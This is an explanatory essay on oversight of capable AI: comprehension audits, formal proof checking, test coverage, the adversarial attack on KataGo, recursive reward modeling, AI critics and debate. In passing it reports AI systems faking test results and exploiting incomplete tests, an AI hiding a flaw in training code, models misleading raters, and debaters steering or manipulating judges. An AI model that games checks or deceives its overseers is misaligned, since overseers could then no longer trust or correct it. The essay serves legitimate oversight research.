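Reviewers who can recognise a flaw may still not look closely enough to notice it. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development work. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The companies' published figures don't measure how well staff understand what they approve.

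To study reviewers' attention, Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. For changes without detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as before. For changes with detectable AI use, the comment rate was 36% of the 2024 level. Human review was least common for accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, covering fewer than 30% of their changes in the full data. Cleaner code could partly explain the drop in comments, and company projects may differ from public ones. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if d were falling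 because reviewers have too much to read.

Their remedy is a "comprehension audit". Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers may use software to find and display their work, but must answer without help from AI. Between them, they must show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain the internal causes of an AI model's behavior, because nobody in the field can do this reliably. If the researchers fail, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work until they have filled the gaps in their understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release.

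If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits. Both figures come from the sampling formula with d = 1, which assumes that auditors never mistake a rehearsed answer for real understanding. If auditors caught only half of the bad answers, they would need 35 and 182 audits respectively. No AI company has yet piloted the scheme.

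This kind of audit can keep d from falling through neglect, but it can't raise d above what attentive experts can achieve. It therefore depends on a group of people being able to understand the system's work. They can with peak-human systems, and often with expert-ensemble ones, since the researchers may pool their knowledge. With a broadly beyond-human system, honest researchers would fail every audit, so the scheme, which Bodkin and colleagues call a "safety brake", could only make the company stop.

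### When the checker is wrong

A checker can also reject correct answers. Chandra and colleagues' final score for GPT-6 Astra on their physics problems includes one error, but they first counted several more. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

Other physics tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine six sets of questions. On the three sets based on existing exercises and examinations, they audited 152 cases recorded as failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The model was at fault in four, and the other 148 were due to faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or bad marking. One marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key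 had the equivalent √6P/18.

Disagreement becomes less informative as the AI gets better. Suppose a checker recognises 90% of flaws but also objects to 5% of sound outputs. With a 1% flaw rate, 10,000 outputs produce 90 justified objections and 495 mistaken ones, so about 15% of objections are justified. If the checker recognises only 5% of flaws, that share falls to 1%. Overruling the AI at every disagreement would then do much more harm than good, but always deferring to it would provide no oversight.

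The physicists could resolve the disagreement by redoing the calculations until they found one side's error. But such reviews tend to focus on answers marked wrong. On four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where all the model's attempts had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key.

### What a proof checker settles

A mechanical check follows a fixed procedure, so it avoids lapses in attention and gaps in expertise. The rules of Go determine who has won. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A laboratory measures whether a new alloy bends or breaks. However capable the AI is, d is close to 1 for flaws that such a check covers and zero for all others.

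Measuring outcomes in a laboratory can miss rare harms. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of 10,000, a trial with 300 patients has about a 3% chance of including at least one case. The harm also has to happen before anyone can measure it, so this method can't be used for actions whose failure would be catastrophic.

Formal proofs have the widest coverage because software verifies each step down to the basic rules of logic, so no case goes untested. Mathematicians most often write them in the language Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years to produce by hand. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

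Anthropic's December 2026 paper on the invariant subspace problem shows what a proof checker does and doesn't settle. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator maps such a space into itself, respecting addition and scaling and stretching lengths by at most a fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator maps some smaller closed subspace (one that includes its own limit points) into itself, apart from the subspace containing only zero. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace.

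*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separately written checkers. All three accepted the proof, which uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The result contradicts two 2023 preprints, one of them by Per Enflo, a leading expert on the problem.

The auditors also had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the intended question, because a single word could have changed its meaning. If the statement had been about Banach spaces, a broader class that includes spaces without angles, the checkers would have accepted a valid proof of something already known, since Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators for some Banach spaces in the 1980s. If it had left out "closed", it would have been false, and Lean rejected the proof when the auditors tried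 that version. So a checker guards against false theorems, but people have to notice when a true theorem isn't the one they wanted.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

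How much people have to read to check a formal proof depends on the statement being proved and hardly at all on the proof itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge produced with Claude is 17.4 million lines long. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accept it and nobody can yet explain why it works. But the statement was in Lean's shared library, where people had reviewed it before the proof existed. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, has more confidence in this proof than in any other he has encountered.

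The classification of finite simple groups is a less reassuring case. An AI system has proved it in Lean, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the writer at Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. When an AI writes both the proof and the definitions, people again have to spot-check the definitions, and d depends on their expertise.

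Checkers can also have bugs, and AI systems are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers added four more checkers to the standard release after two rounds of bugs in August 2026. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent. Lean's official checker has verified that proof, so the new checker's safety doesn't depend on trusting Claude. An AI might in principle find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem, but the programmer who supervised Claude's work has not seen any AI agent try this without someone asking it to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A proof that several independent checkers accept seems about as safe as any evidence people have.

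A mechanical check of a formal proof doesn't verify the English text that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper. The formal theorem can be correct even if the written explanation is wrong, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the explanation.

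DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole practice. They argue that a theorem earns belief when mathematicians have read, criticised and used it, and that a flood of unread proofs wastes the human attention this requires. This is hard to maintain as an argument about correctness after the Riemann proof, but it is stronger as an argument about workload, because people still have to read the statements. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day because of errors. None of the three had come with Lean code.

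### Incomplete tests and the attacks on Go programs

Most mechanical checks cover much less than a proof. A program with ten settings of ten options each has ten billion configurations, so a million tests would cover 0.01% of them. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. As systems become more general, people can test a smaller share of their possible tasks.

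Gaps in test coverage do more damage when a developer uses test results to select or train an AI. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 attempts at a difficult program, and 100 are correct and pass the tests. If 2% of the 9,900 faulty programs also pass, that adds 198 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 95% of the programs that pass are wrong, because correct programs are rarer but faulty ones still pass at the same rate.

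Training on the results makes this worse because it reinforces whatever passes. If a system can recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs more easily than it can solve the problem, training will favour the shortcut. Bodkin and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems delivered incomplete programs or faked test results. A more capable system can find more of these shortcuts, so an incomplete test may become less reliable as ability rises, whereas a proof checker does not.

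Go provides the clearest evidence of what ordinary testing can miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable to versions of the attack even after training against it.

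Burden asked whether a chess computer that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur would count as "good at chess". KataGo is a real example. The check on each game was perfect, but KataGo earned its reputation against opponents who played normally. In the sampling formula, ε was tiny for those games and close to 1 against the attacker. No number of ordinary games would have given a good estimate of ε against the attacker.

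Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on T, the set of tasks. It does if T consists of games against typical strong players, but not if every possible opponent counts as a separate task, because it does not do at least as well as people on all of them. Published claims of superhuman ability almost always refer to average performance, so a system can fit them and still make errors that a beginner would recognise. This partly helps overseers, because d need not be zero for every mistake a superhuman system makes. The mistakes can still be hard to find. Exposing KataGo's took another AI, many training games and a referee that was never wrong.

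### The verdict under each definition

For a peak-human system, spot-checks by attentive specialists can meet the practical standard. A few hundred good checks will usually expose a flaw rate of 1%, and comprehension audits could help keep the checks good. Spot-checks can't guarantee that a particular output is safe, so work in which a single miss would be catastrophic needs a full review or a mechanical check. Most everyday spot-checking implicitly assumes peak-human ability, because it treats d as high and fixed.

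For an expert-ensemble system, spot-checks are sufficient only if a coordinated team makes them. Reviewers working individually will find flaws within their own fields and may conclude that the process works, even though they miss flaws that span fields. Tests and proofs can do some of the checking, as long as the team writes or reviews the specification together.

For a narrow-domain superhuman system, whether these checks are sufficient depends on the field. In mathematics, proof checkers are enough to establish that a stated theorem is true, even when nobody understands the proof. In Go, the rules determine who won each game, but they don't show whether the program will blunder in the next one. Law has neither proofs nor a reliable way to score the work, so people outside law can catch only the flaws that fall within their own fields, and spot-checks of the legal work itself are insufficient.

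For a broadly beyond-human system, human spot-checks fail by both standards. The d for its most dangerous flaws would be close to zero and impossible to measure, so a clean sample would be very weak evidence that no such flaws exist. Proof checking comes closest to being judged the same way under all four definitions, but it guarantees only what people have managed to specify. People can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but they have no comparable statement of what makes a contract fair or an economic plan safe. A system far more capable than people could satisfy every specification they wrote and still do something they would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

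## Recursive reward modeling and AI-assisted evaluation

Recursive reward modeling gives reviewers AI assistants trained on easier tasks. The assistants are meant to raise d, the term in the sampling formula for the chance that a reviewer recognises a flaw.

### How the recursion works

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the method as an extension of ordinary reward modeling:

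1. People judge an AI's work on a task they understand, and developers train the AI on these judgements through a reward model, as in RLHF. This AI becomes the first assistant.
2. The assistant helps people judge a second AI's work on a harder task. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and developers use it to train the second AI.
3. The second AI helps people judge a third AI on a harder task still, and so on.

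One example of recursive reward modeling is training an AI to write fantasy novels. Nobody can read a whole novel for every training judgement, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so people can train the assistants with ordinary reward modeling.

Recursive reward modeling requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps people judge. Together, the assistants must cover every aspect of the result, because training can push any unassessed aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions.

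*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method similar to recursive reward modeling. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round. Amplification helps people produce answers for the AI to imitate, whereas recursive reward modeling helps them judge what the AI has produced. On five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, amplification learned almost as fast as training on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the tests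 didn't show whether people can split up real problems.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Recursive reward modeling and RLHF both rest on the premise that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a fuller case for this in a later essay (*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, 2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and both committees can accept a bad paper.

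Leike's most formal argument concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. Critics answer that this example assumes what it should prove, since NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions. Outside NP, checking work can be much harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the author can pick an easy case, while the checker must handle any program the author submits. Everyday experience may also make checking seem easier than it is, because people mostly delegate work they know how to check.

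The best reply is that an overseer doesn't have to accept every kind of program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the overseer can send it back and ask for a clearer version. But this also means rejecting good work whose quality isn't obvious.

Leike accepts that work designed to pass review may be much harder to judge, and gives the example of an AI that hides a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers the code uses. A comment on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that training on reviewers' approval automatically rewards strategies that fool them, so judging loses its advantage. Experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in which RLHF-trained models misled raters, are evidence that this can happen.

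Much of the disagreement arises because people use "judging" to mean different things. It is usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone else has pointed out, such as a contradiction between two clauses or an input that crashes a program. But certifying that a large program has no security hole can be harder than writing a secure one. In recursive reward modeling, the assistants search for flaws and people confirm what the assistants find, so the premise holds best for tasks whose flaws are easy to demonstrate and least well for tasks where someone has to guarantee that no flaw exists.

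OpenAI's automatic code reviewer shows how large the advantage can be in practice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But as its computation was reduced, it lost accuracy faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't measure how many flaws both the reviewer and the people had missed.

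### The power station contract with three assistants

For the 4,000-page contract, a developer might first train three assistants. Tax lawyers rate one assistant's comments on short payment clauses, engineers rate another's comments on turbine specifications, and litigators rate a third's reading of past court decisions. Each group judges material it understands without help. The assistants then examine pairs of drafts by the contract-writing AI, and a senior lawyer uses their findings to choose the better draft in each pair. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to train the contract-writing AI.

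This arrangement works well for flaws that are hard to find but easy to show. An assistant can put the definition on page 40 next to the guarantee on page 2,900, and the lawyer will see the conflict within minutes.

The penalty clause is harder because it spans engineering and tax. The engineering assistant may correctly approve the output figures, and the tax assistant the tax treatment, while nobody checks what the two imply together. Training could make the problem worse, since a draft that exploits the combination loses no reward. The developer would need another assistant for questions that cross fields, and people able to judge that assistant's work.

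### How errors combine

Suppose a verdict on the contract needs 20 independent sub-judgements, each 97% reliable. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each sub-judgement to be about 99.5% reliable. With 200 sub-judgements at 97%, all would be right in about one contract in 440.

The damage depends on how the lawyer combines the results. If the lawyer rejects a draft whenever any assistant objects, a flawless draft has a 46% chance of rejection. A draft with one flaw passes only if the relevant assistant misses it and the other 19 raise no false alarm, which happens less than 2% of the time. Most errors therefore reject good drafts rather than let bad ones through. That may be acceptable when a miss would be catastrophic, but a lawyer who sees so many false alarms may start to ignore them.

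Redundancy helps a great deal if errors are independent. If three assistants, each wrong 3% of the time, vote on each of 20 sub-judgements, the majority is right 99.7% of the time on each one, and all 20 majorities are right 95% of the time. But if two of those three percentage points of error come from a blind spot that all three assistants share, voting can't correct those errors. The chance that all 20 majorities are right is then 66%, and adding more copies of the assistant never raises it above 67%.

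Errors can also be correlated across sub-judgements. In the extreme case, a single fault makes all 20 wrong 3% of the time, and otherwise all 20 are right. The chance of a fully correct verdict is then 97% instead of 54%, but when the verdict is wrong, no assistant disagrees, so the lawyer gets no warning. A drafting AI that learned to trigger the fault could make it far more common.

People are useful partly because they make different mistakes from AI systems, a benefit that is lost when they adopt the assistant's opinion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured how similar these mistakes are on 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and an AI model, but 0.60 for two AI models from different companies, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

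### What AI critics do for reviewers

Most experiments have tested a single round of assistance, in which an AI criticises a piece of work to help a person judge it. An early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found that reviewers with AI-written critiques noticed more flaws of every severity in about the same time, with the largest increase in minor flaws. Leike, who worked on the study, put the overall increase at 50% and noted that the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't superhuman.

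McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to realistic programming tasks in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience hid subtle bugs in AI-written code and recorded them, so the researchers had known flaws to test against. The researchers used contractors' ratings of earlier critiques to train a model called CriticGPT to write critiques. It caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code for about 50 minutes. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

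CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone and caught a similar number of real ones. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform their models, so CriticGPT was better than these contractors but not necessarily than the best programmers. They called critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling and didn't know whether it would support further steps.

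Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether further levels of critique help in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions, judge pairs of other people's answers, or judge pairs of critiques, a setup that resembles debate. On 64 high-school mathematics questions, accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Some of this gain comes from the extra work behind each later judgement. A majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about as much effort as one critique of critiques, scored 82%. On civil service questions, critiques of critiques beat the five-person vote by only two percentage points, or one or two questions out of 64.

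The graduates then judged AI models that outperformed them. The table shows their accuracy with the larger of two models.

| What the graduates judged | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they answered alone) | 44% | 34% |
| AI answers | 69% | 67% |
| AI critiques of those answers | 70% | 64% |
| AI critiques of the critiques | 66% | 72% |

The model's answers were right 63% of the time in mathematics and 66% in English, so the graduates slightly improved on them. Most of the graduates' gain over working alone came from seeing the AI's answers, and the higher levels had no consistent effect. Wen, Lou and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got wrong, the ones where an overseer would be needed most. "Superhuman" in their title means better than these 32 people at school and university exams.

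In separate tests without people, the AI models gained little from criticising critiques. When both answers provided were wrong, one model's critiques reached the right answer only 1% of the time, and another's 14%. Critics that mainly choose between the answers they receive can't correct a mistake that all the answers share.

A weaker model's critiques can improve a stronger model's work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems wrote critiques for one that solved 72%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%. Poor critiques reduced the benefit, and the result doesn't show that the weaker model could tell when the final answer was acceptable.

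### When help makes reviewers agree with the AI

Recent experiments have tested whether reviewers still correct an AI assistant's mistakes when it helps them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. People who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided reviewers on sentences it had misjudged. People who saw only its search results and quotations did better than unaided reviewers where its verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong.

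Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and gave the remaining cases, along with this evidence, to human reviewers. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But as the reviewers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

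*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that people with AI assistance were less accurate on questions the AI got wrong. The researchers combined judgements from 416 people into committees of three. On the questions that one AI model got wrong, unaided committees were right 37% of the time, while committees that chose from the AI's three best answers were right 21% of the time. A second method, similar to recursive reward modeling, split each task into subtasks and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. With this method, accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36% to 22%. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed under either method, because the aided committees did better on questions the AI got right. The comparison doesn't prove that the assistance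 caused the drop, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study with a similar pattern. After reading the same AI-written critique of a research paper, four people rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement doesn't show which ratings were better, but four reviewers who rely on one critique may provide little more information than one reviewer.

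These results favour assistants that present evidence over assistants that recommend a verdict. Reviewers may also do better if they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though neither of the two larger studies tested this.

### Decisions without short justifications

An assistant can help people easily confirm a flaw only if a short piece of evidence shows the flaw. Leike discusses an AI that predicts how a new drug will affect the body but can't explain its prediction. People with equally capable assistants still couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without a trial, and a trial could miss side effects that appear years later.

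The same problem could arise in the contract if the AI recommended settling disputes in one country because of thousands of weak patterns in past cases. The case-law assistant could cite five supporting decisions, but they would not be the real reason for the recommendation. Splitting the question into 20 parts wouldn't help either, because no small group of patterns decides the answer. If developers reward assistants for explanations that lawyers find convincing, they may get convincing explanations that have little to do with how the AI reached its decision.

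A track record can replace an explanation when similar decisions come up often and the results arrive quickly. If lawyers predict 60% of disputes correctly and the AI predicts 70%, a test needs about 140 resolved disputes for an 80% chance of confirming that the AI is better, at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many results is feasible for disputes over parking fines but not for disputes over power stations.

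An overseer can refuse any decision that comes without checkable evidence. Leike recommends this for code that relies on an AI's unexplained "intuition". The policy is safe but gives up some of the advantage of a more capable system, and competitors may not be willing to do the same.

It is uncertain how often such decisions occur. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues compared the flaws a model could detect with those it could describe. Leike called the gap surprisingly small but worried that it didn't shrink as models grew. Results from a 2022 model are also weak evidence about systems that can now prove theorems nobody yet understands.

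### Does the method suit expert teams best?

Because the method divides work among assistants, it seems well suited to AI at the expert-ensemble level. Specialists can train an assistant in each field, and the person in charge doesn't need to master them all. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers judge only the people who report to them, yet the company as a whole solves problems that no individual could evaluate.

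This argument is sound for flaws within one field. It is weaker for flaws that cross fields, because someone still has to notice that two correct findings conflict when combined. Those flaws are the reason this level is harder to oversee than peak-human AI. The method also doesn't have to divide work by specialty. The novel-writing example divides it into plot, grammar and character, all of which one reader could judge. The method therefore improves most on an unaided reviewer when the AI is at the expert-ensemble level, but it would probably be more reliable with peak-human AI.

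The division fails if the AI relies on a concept that no specialist has. Nobody could rate an assistant's use of the concept, so the first round of training couldn't begin. People could still check consequences they can state in familiar terms, such as whether the turbine delivers the promised power. They could also ask the AI to teach them the concept, as mathematicians learn new theories from each other. But teaching works only if people can learn the concept in a reasonable time and tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

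The 2018 proposal aimed at "superhuman performance in a wide variety of general domains", without specifying whom the AI would outperform or by how much. Its examples, however, assume that people can judge every part of the work, which fits the expert-ensemble level. In 2022 Leike wrote that the method "won't scale indefinitely" and only needed to work well enough to supervise AI that does alignment research. Such a system would have to exceed people in only a few fields, so his claim is much closer to one about narrow-domain AI.

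### The verdict under each definition

AI-assisted evaluation can meet the practical standard for peak-human systems. Good specialists can confirm most of the flaws an assistant finds, and the assistant saves them from searching thousands of pages. The specialists still have to judge for themselves, so it is safer for the assistant to show them evidence than to recommend a verdict.

At the expert-ensemble level, the method is promising but unproven. It could be sufficient by the practical standard if the assistants also cover questions that cross fields and don't share too many blind spots. The studies above mostly tested one round of help with contractors or paid raters. None trained a succession of assistants under specialists and then used them to oversee work that no individual could judge.

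With narrow-domain superhuman AI, how well AI-assisted evaluation works depends on whether the system's decisions have reasons that people can check. The best lawyers could confirm a contradiction in the legal AI's contract even if they would never have found it. But they couldn't confirm a forecast based on thousands of weak patterns, so the method is insufficient for decisions of that kind unless outcomes arrive often enough to test them.

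When a system is broadly beyond human ability, the method fails by the ideal standard and is unreliable by the practical one. People could still confirm some simple flaws, but they couldn't judge whether the assistants had found the important ones. Assistants able to find those flaws would themselves be too capable for people to judge, so people would need a reason to trust them that the method doesn't provide.

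## Debate: what the theorems assume

Recursive reward modeling can leave people relying on AI assistants that are too capable for them to judge. In debate, two equally capable AIs argue before a weaker judge, who rewards the winner, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Researchers have proved that debate can lead a judge to correct verdicts on questions far beyond its own ability. But the proofs cover only one way in which the AIs can be superior to the judge, and they assume a lot about the judge.

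### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. Both systems may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either one to defend a falsehood.

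"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, or even hear every argument about these two. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has abandoned her answer. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument.

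Developers would train one model to play both sides, as they do with Go programs. Once the model has learned to give answers it can defend, users can take its opening answer without running the debate. All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present it as something to test in each setting, and the theorems show what follows if it is true.

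### One path through a billion endings

The main theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length n = 100, n^3 is a million steps, while 2^n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, is about 10^30.

Let H be this program and q the question. If H has to answer alone, it can decide only the problems in the class P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. If Alice may first supply a statement x for H to check, it can decide the problems in NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins only if

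there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there must be a statement she can make that holds up for every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". With polynomially many exchanges, optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems include working out perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on its length.

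For example, there are 54,400,028 primes among the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose Alice claims there are 54,400,029. She must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits that count in the same way. After 30 such choices, only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

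This tree of choices has 2^30 endings, or about 1.07 billion, and the judge inspects one. Inspecting them all at one minute each would take about 2,000 years. Doubling the range adds one choice, so a debate about the numbers up to 2^1,000 needs only 1,000 choices, although no computer could go through all the numbers in that range.

A single ending is enough because Bob chose it. If Alice had miscounted one number, a random spot-check would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the error, but Bob can go directly to it. If Alice's counts are all correct, none of Bob's choices leads to an error.

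The theorem therefore allows an enormous capability gap. Irving and colleagues describe the agents as "exponentially smarter than the judge", but "smarter" here means able to do more computation. Given enough time, the judge could work out everything Bob knows about primes. The debaters have no facts or concepts that the judge lacks, and they can't talk the judge into a wrong verdict.

### What the judge has to get right

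The judge must decide the last small question correctly. Suppose the judge misclassifies one number in a million, which would hardly matter in ordinary use. In the debate, the judge would then get about 1,000 of the billion possible endings wrong, and a dishonest Bob can steer an honest Alice to any of them. Even a single mistake in the whole range would let Bob win every time, if he knew where it was. AI systems trained to win debates have a strong incentive to find such mistakes.

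Irving and colleagues knew that people make errors of this kind. They discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks, and suggest choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote. They hope that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. It is an open question whether people are above that threshold.

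"AI Safety via Debate" also raises the concern that a very capable system might manipulate the judge. It proposes keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take several of them and the opponent would have time to warn the judge. This works only if the opponent notices the manipulation and the judge believes the warning.

Unfamiliar concepts are a separate difficulty. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference. If they agree that left adjoints are unique and that a certain functor is a left adjoint, the judge can conclude that the functor is unique without knowing what either term means. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. It works because mathematicians use these terms according to exact rules, which nobody has for deciding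 whether a contract is "commercially reasonable".

Finally, the honest debater has to be able to win. Bob could expose Alice's false count only because he knew the true count for every half. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can work out such counts. Most later work tries to remove that assumption.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

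The first important repair to debate dealt with evasive answers. A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous term and decide what it means only after hearing the objection. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination, which lets participants question separate copies of a debater. A copy that hasn't seen the objection can't adjust its answer to fit. Creating such a copy of a language model only requires running the model again without the earlier messages. Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. However, it requires copies that can't communicate, and the proof still gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

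Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that last assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They model human judgement as an "oracle" that answers questions such as whether a study has a serious flaw. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is, so a person checking a contract would read a fixed number of sentences whether it ran to 40 pages or 4,000.

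People often disagree, so another version lets the oracle's answers vary. Suppose Alice, an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning, excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

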